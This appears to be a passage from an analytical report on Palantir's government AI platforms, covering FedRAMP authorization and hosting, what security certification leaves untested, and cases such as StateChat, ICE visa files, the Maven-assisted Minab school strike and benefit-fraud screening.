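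| Company | Product | Agency authorizations | Level shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Databricks on AWS GovCloud | 5 | None |
| Snowflake | The Data Cloud on AWS GovCloud (High) | 2 | High |
| IBM | IBM Cloud for Government | 4 | None |
| SAS | SAS AI and Analytics for Government | 1 | None |
| Salesforce | Salesforce Government Cloud Plus | 64 | None |
| Alteryx | Not confirmed | – | – |

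The list doesn't give authorization dates, and the department published its justification five months earlier, in December 2025. Salesforce is very unlikely to have collected all 64 of its authorizations in those five months, so it almost certainly had some by December. SAS has only one, so it is much less certain to have had it by then. The list also leaves out IL4 and IL5, which the department counted in Palantir's favor.

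Even so, the department's premise was too broad. Most of the companies it named were established federal suppliers with authorized products, and Snowflake had a product authorized at High by May 2026. To show that choosing one of these companies would have meant waiting, the department would have had to identify the product it would have bought, its authorization level and the level the farm data required.

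A rival without the required authorization level could also have used a host. If Knox's 90-day claim is accurate, the wait would have taken up about 8% of the three-year agreement. A one-year wait would still have left two years to place orders, though that would have been too late for urgent work.

### What hosted vendors gain and what they give up

Hosting makes the most sense for a small company that doesn't know yet whether agencies will buy its product, since it could spend years and millions of dollars on its own authorization and may never get a customer. Palantir makes this case for FedStart, saying businesses with useful technology often lack the time or money to build the environments the Defense Department requires. Manifest fits that description fairly well. Agencies also benefit from having more products to choose from, including some that could replace parts of Palantir's own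 software.

In return, the vendor depends on its host. Under the terms in the AWS Marketplace listing, a company that doesn't renew its FedStart contract loses access when the contract ends. The software should be fairly easy to move because containers and Helm charts are open standards, but the security evidence is harder because much of it describes Palantir's environment. A vendor that leaves would have to find another host or go through its own assessment, and its agency customers would have to review their ATOs. Knightscope signed a two-year agreement in July 2025, so it will face this choice in mid-2027.

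Relying on Palantir for hosting is more awkward for companies that sell similar products. Primer uses FedStart to offer agencies AI tools that search text and produce graphs, maps and profiles of people and organizations, which is close to what Gotham does. Virtualitics joined to sell software that helps the military plan its readiness, and the armed forces also use Palantir's platforms for planning (Virtualitics, 2025). These companies pay Palantir for hosting at a price Palantir sets, so an agency that picks Primer over Gotham may still be sending some of its money to Palantir. Since the listing includes charges for extra usage, Palantir can presumably also see how quickly a competitor's government business is growing.

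Competition from other hosts limits the terms Palantir can set. Besides Knox, the marketplace lists Project Hosts, whose Azure environment has eight agency authorizations, and Second Front Systems' Game Warden, which has three. Palantir's partnership with Knox could weaken this competition if the two companies start referring customers to each other instead of bidding against each other.

Hosting also means that one security failure can affect many products, because they share the same infrastructure and suppliers. After reports of a security incident at RapidFort, Knox had to check whether its customers were affected, and it said it found no evidence that they were.

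A vendor can become less dependent on its host by seeking its own certification once it has enough government customers, as Anthropic appears to be doing. This is easier for Anthropic than for a company the size of Manifest. The 20x process may make certification affordable for smaller vendors, but until FedRAMP issues Class D certifications through 20x, those that need High will have to stay with a host or pay for the older assessment.

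## What the authorization does not test

A FedRAMP High certification is evidence that a system is secure, whether the vendor earned it directly or through a host. An agency that plans to rely on AI has more than security to check. Suppose it wants to use AIP to look for fraud among people who receive food benefits. It would have to answer four questions:

1. Is the system secure, so that nobody without permission can read or change the recipients' records?
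2. Are the AI's outputs reliable, so that most of the people it flags have actually committed fraud?
3. Is it lawful to use these records for this purpose?
4. Is the resulting decision sound, or does the agency cut off benefits because of a flag that nobody checked?

### How far FedRAMP's controls reach

FedRAMP deals with the first question. A High rating reflects the harm that leaked, altered or unavailable data could cause, not the harm from a wrong answer. The control families in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* have the same focus.

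The High baseline's controls on data validity and integrity do not ensure that data is reliable. SI-10 requires a system to check that the information people enter is valid, and SI-7 requires tools that detect unauthorized changes. An out-of-date address passes both checks if it has the right format and nobody has tampered with it. Security specialists call data "intact" when nobody has altered it improperly, even if it was wrong from the start.

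The NIST catalog behind FedRAMP High contains controls on privacy reviews and the accuracy of personal records. But NIST puts them in a separate privacy baseline, and FedRAMP built its High baseline from NIST's security baseline. The agency remains responsible for the privacy controls.

### The rules that cover the rest

The main rule on reliability and sound decisions is an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also train the staff who use it, keep a human able to step in, and give the people affected a way to appeal.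 Agencies had until April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

Food-benefit screening would probably qualify as high-impact if caseworkers based their decisions mainly on the AI's flags. But the agency decides whether its own system qualifies, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements. The memo also excludes national security systems. Under a second memo, from December 2025, agencies must put "truth-seeking" requirements for language models into their contracts, including for some systems that aren't high-impact.

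Two older laws deal with the use of personal data. Under the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency must complete a privacy impact assessment before it buys or develops technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment explains what data the agency will collect, why, and with whom it will share it. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts record sharing between agencies and requires them to keep records accurate and complete enough to treat people fairly. However, it protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems from parts of it.

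### StateChat: a false answer from a secure system

The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, uses Foundry's generative AI features and serves tens of thousands of employees. Suppose one of them asks how much the department will pay toward shipping a car home, and StateChat answers from a policy that the department replaced last year. The answer is wrong even though all the security controls worked. The employee had permission to ask, the connection was encrypted and the system logged the exchange.

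The State Department relies on a Foundry testing tool called the Evals Suite to catch such mistakes. In its case for buying Palantir's software, the department calls the suite "critical for ensuring high-fidelity, bias-free responses" because it provides a systematic way to test, validate and monitor StateChat's responses. "Ensuring" is too strong. The document is evidence that the department can test StateChat, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is accurate, because it doesn't include an error rate, a description of the test questions or a comparison with another tool.

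Tools of this kind generally ask the chatbot a set of questions and score its answers against staff-approved ones. The score therefore depends on who chose the questions and when. A test set about travel rules won't reveal mistakes about security clearances, and if nobody updates the set after a policy changes, the tool will score the outdated answer as correct.

The high-impact rules may not apply to StateChat. Employees who use a chatbot to draft memos or look things up usually don't base decisions about people's rights on it. If a consular officer began relying on StateChat to judge visa applications, it would probably become high-impact, with no change to its security status.

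### Visa files: reliable software, weak records

A model that summarizes its sources perfectly can still mislead if the sources are poor. Tang reports that the Homeland Security inspector general sampled 120 visa-screening files in 2022 and found that 13 lacked sufficient support for the analysts' conclusions. Failed data transfers had also left case notes incomplete. All three of the inspector general's recommendations were still open on 9 October 2026, two days after ICE published its decision to move these records onto Foundry.

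Thirteen in 120 is about 11%. If the sample was random, the rate across all files was probably between 6% and 18%. A conclusion without enough support can still be correct, so this rate isn't the share of wrong visa decisions. The audit also examined the old system, so it isn't evidence against Palantir's software.

The move could help, since keeping the records and the analysis on one platform means fewer transfers that can fail. But the migration is a large data transfer, and Tang notes that ICE's justification contains nothing about verifying the data that arrives. If an analyst asks AIP to summarize a file with missing notes, the summary may read as smoothly as one of a complete file. The Privacy Act's accuracy requirement offers little protection here, because most visa applicants are neither citizens nor permanent residents.

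### Maven and the strike on Minab

Out-of-date records had far worse consequences in Iran. The Maven Smart System is Palantir's targeting platform for the US military. According to a Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates plans of attack. Because Maven is classified, it comes under Defense Department approvals such as IL6 instead of FedRAMP, and those also assess security.

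On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes the most detailed account of what went wrong, which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review gave to Bloomberg.

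US databases listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall apparently separated the school from the neighboring base by 2017. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff then entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven's output listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists now took minutes instead of hours.

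Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, the officials said, although it's unclear why. Few people remained to catch the mistake because the military had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the site before the launch. With more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, there was also less time for other checks.

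Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing shows its software to be at fault, and that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. Palantir's position is consistent with this account, since the false label was in the government's records before Maven received it. But after the strike, the company added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, much as some users had assumed Maven already did. These features have reportedly caught some anomalies.

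An earlier account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argued that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. The two accounts are fairly consistent, since people failed to correct the record and some of them trusted the software to detect the error.

The role of language models is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither account establishes that Claude processed the Minab record. It is also not established how Maven came to recommend the site or what the person who approved the strike looked at. EconoTimes'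 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, though this is not a finding.

The Pentagon's investigation might settle some of this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers told staff that the findings would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Bloomberg, cited in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). They were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

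A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by striking the school without doing "everything feasible to verify" that it was a military target. An attacker has a duty to verify its targets whatever software it uses. The Defense Department declined to comment on the finding, and President Trump has suggested that Iran hit the school. Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon also needs a rule for what happens after a strike does grave harm to civilians, since nothing now requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting. He writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

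A correct output can also lead to a bad decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, an early version of Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The commander called in an attack on it that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven has made strikes more accurate or reduced civilian harm. But a rise in deaths after Maven's introduction doesn't show that Maven caused it, because the number and type of strikes also affect the death toll.

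### Who may use the data, and for what

In civilian agencies, most of the public dispute is about whether personal data is used lawfully. In April 2026 American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued the IRS, ICE, the Department of Homeland Security, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. FedScoop reports that the suit concerns the "use of Palantir systems for surveillance and personal data analysis."

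Palantir executives told FedScoop that same week that no other agency would have access to the farmers' records in the company's work for the Agriculture Department, and that the work had no surveillance component. They also said that if the system makes an error about permissions, the user gets no access. Agriculture staff are "the ones who are actually configuring and making all the decisions," one executive said, and a governance board at the department decides who may see which data.

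These protections are sensible, but they don't address the lawsuit's claims. The Agriculture Department isn't a defendant, and the five agencies being sued can set up their own systems differently. Access controls also enforce whatever policy the agency has chosen. Tang mentions court filings alleging that ICE used its Palantir-built case system to compile dossiers on people who observed its operations. If that's true, the controls may have worked as intended, because the agents had permission to use the system.

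The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, is trying to find out what Palantir does with food-benefit data. In July 2026, EPIC (2026) asked the Agriculture Department for its contracts and correspondence with Palantir on benefit fraud, and for any studies of how well the company's software detects it. A $250,000 pilot had run from 6 April to 18 June. Four days after it ended, the department began a one-year contract for a larger platform. EPIC gives the contract's value as both $29.4 million and $27.9 million. The department had little time to study the pilot's final results before the contract began, although staff may have evaluated the pilot as it ran.

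In 2025, 42 million people used these benefits, so a system that wrongly flagged 1% of them would put 420,000 people under suspicion. EPIC warns that inaccurate detection could take groceries away from eligible families. The department has also collected Social Security numbers and home addresses from 29 states, and the Justice Department is suing states that refused to hand over their data. EPIC says Palantir's contracts may be connected to this effort but doesn't claim to have shown that they are.

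If Agriculture staff control the configuration, as Palantir's account implies, the department has to explain where the data came from, how often the flags are wrong and how people can appeal. The company's assurance about surveillance is harder to assess. Its executives made it two weeks after the fraud pilot began under the same purchase agreement. Whether fraud screening counts as surveillance depends on how it works, which the records EPIC has requested might show.

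### When the model changes

Evidence about reliability can also become outdated. An agency that has tested one model inside AIP knows little about how reliable the next one will be, even if the platform stays the same.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance. Maven ran Claude when the government moved to ban Anthropic's products. *A Judge Just Called This Pentagon AI Ban Illegal* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. She concluded that the government had retaliated because Anthropic resisted unrestricted use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The ruling didn't require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and Palantir's Shyam Sankar said the Pentagon had replaced it by October.

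Palantir promotes the ability to replace models, and the State Department cited it in its case for Foundry. But switching models can change the answers a great deal, even when permissions and encryption stay the same. Two models may extract different locations from the same intelligence report or differ in how readily they express uncertainty, and staff who had learned where the old model goes wrong have to learn this again for the new one. FedRAMP's new rules on changes don't require anyone to repeat the accuracy tests, so the agency has to do that itself.

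Testing a replacement model can be quick, at least for narrow tasks. Ehsan reports that, according to Sankar, Palantir found five production tasks within 24 hours on which Nemotron Ultra, an open model from Nvidia, beat leading commercial models without further training. It's hard to tell whether five is a lot without knowing how many tasks the company tried. Still, the result suggests that an agency with good tests of its own could compare models in days.

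In June 2026 Palantir launched an engine that lets agencies run and adapt Nvidia's open models under their own control. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the engine keeps each customer's data separate, requires explicit authorization to use the data and allows full audits. An agency that runs an open model on its own systems depends less on the model's developer, so a dispute like the one with Anthropic would disrupt its work less.

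The engine also collects records of how staff use a model and trains the model further on them, so the model can keep changing after the agency has tested it. If analysts often accept thinly supported conclusions, as in some of the visa files, the model may learn to produce more of them. Training also raises a privacy question, because people gave the agency their information for another purpose. The engine provides a right to have data erased, but deleting someone's file from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. To do that reliably, the agency may have to retrain the model without the file.
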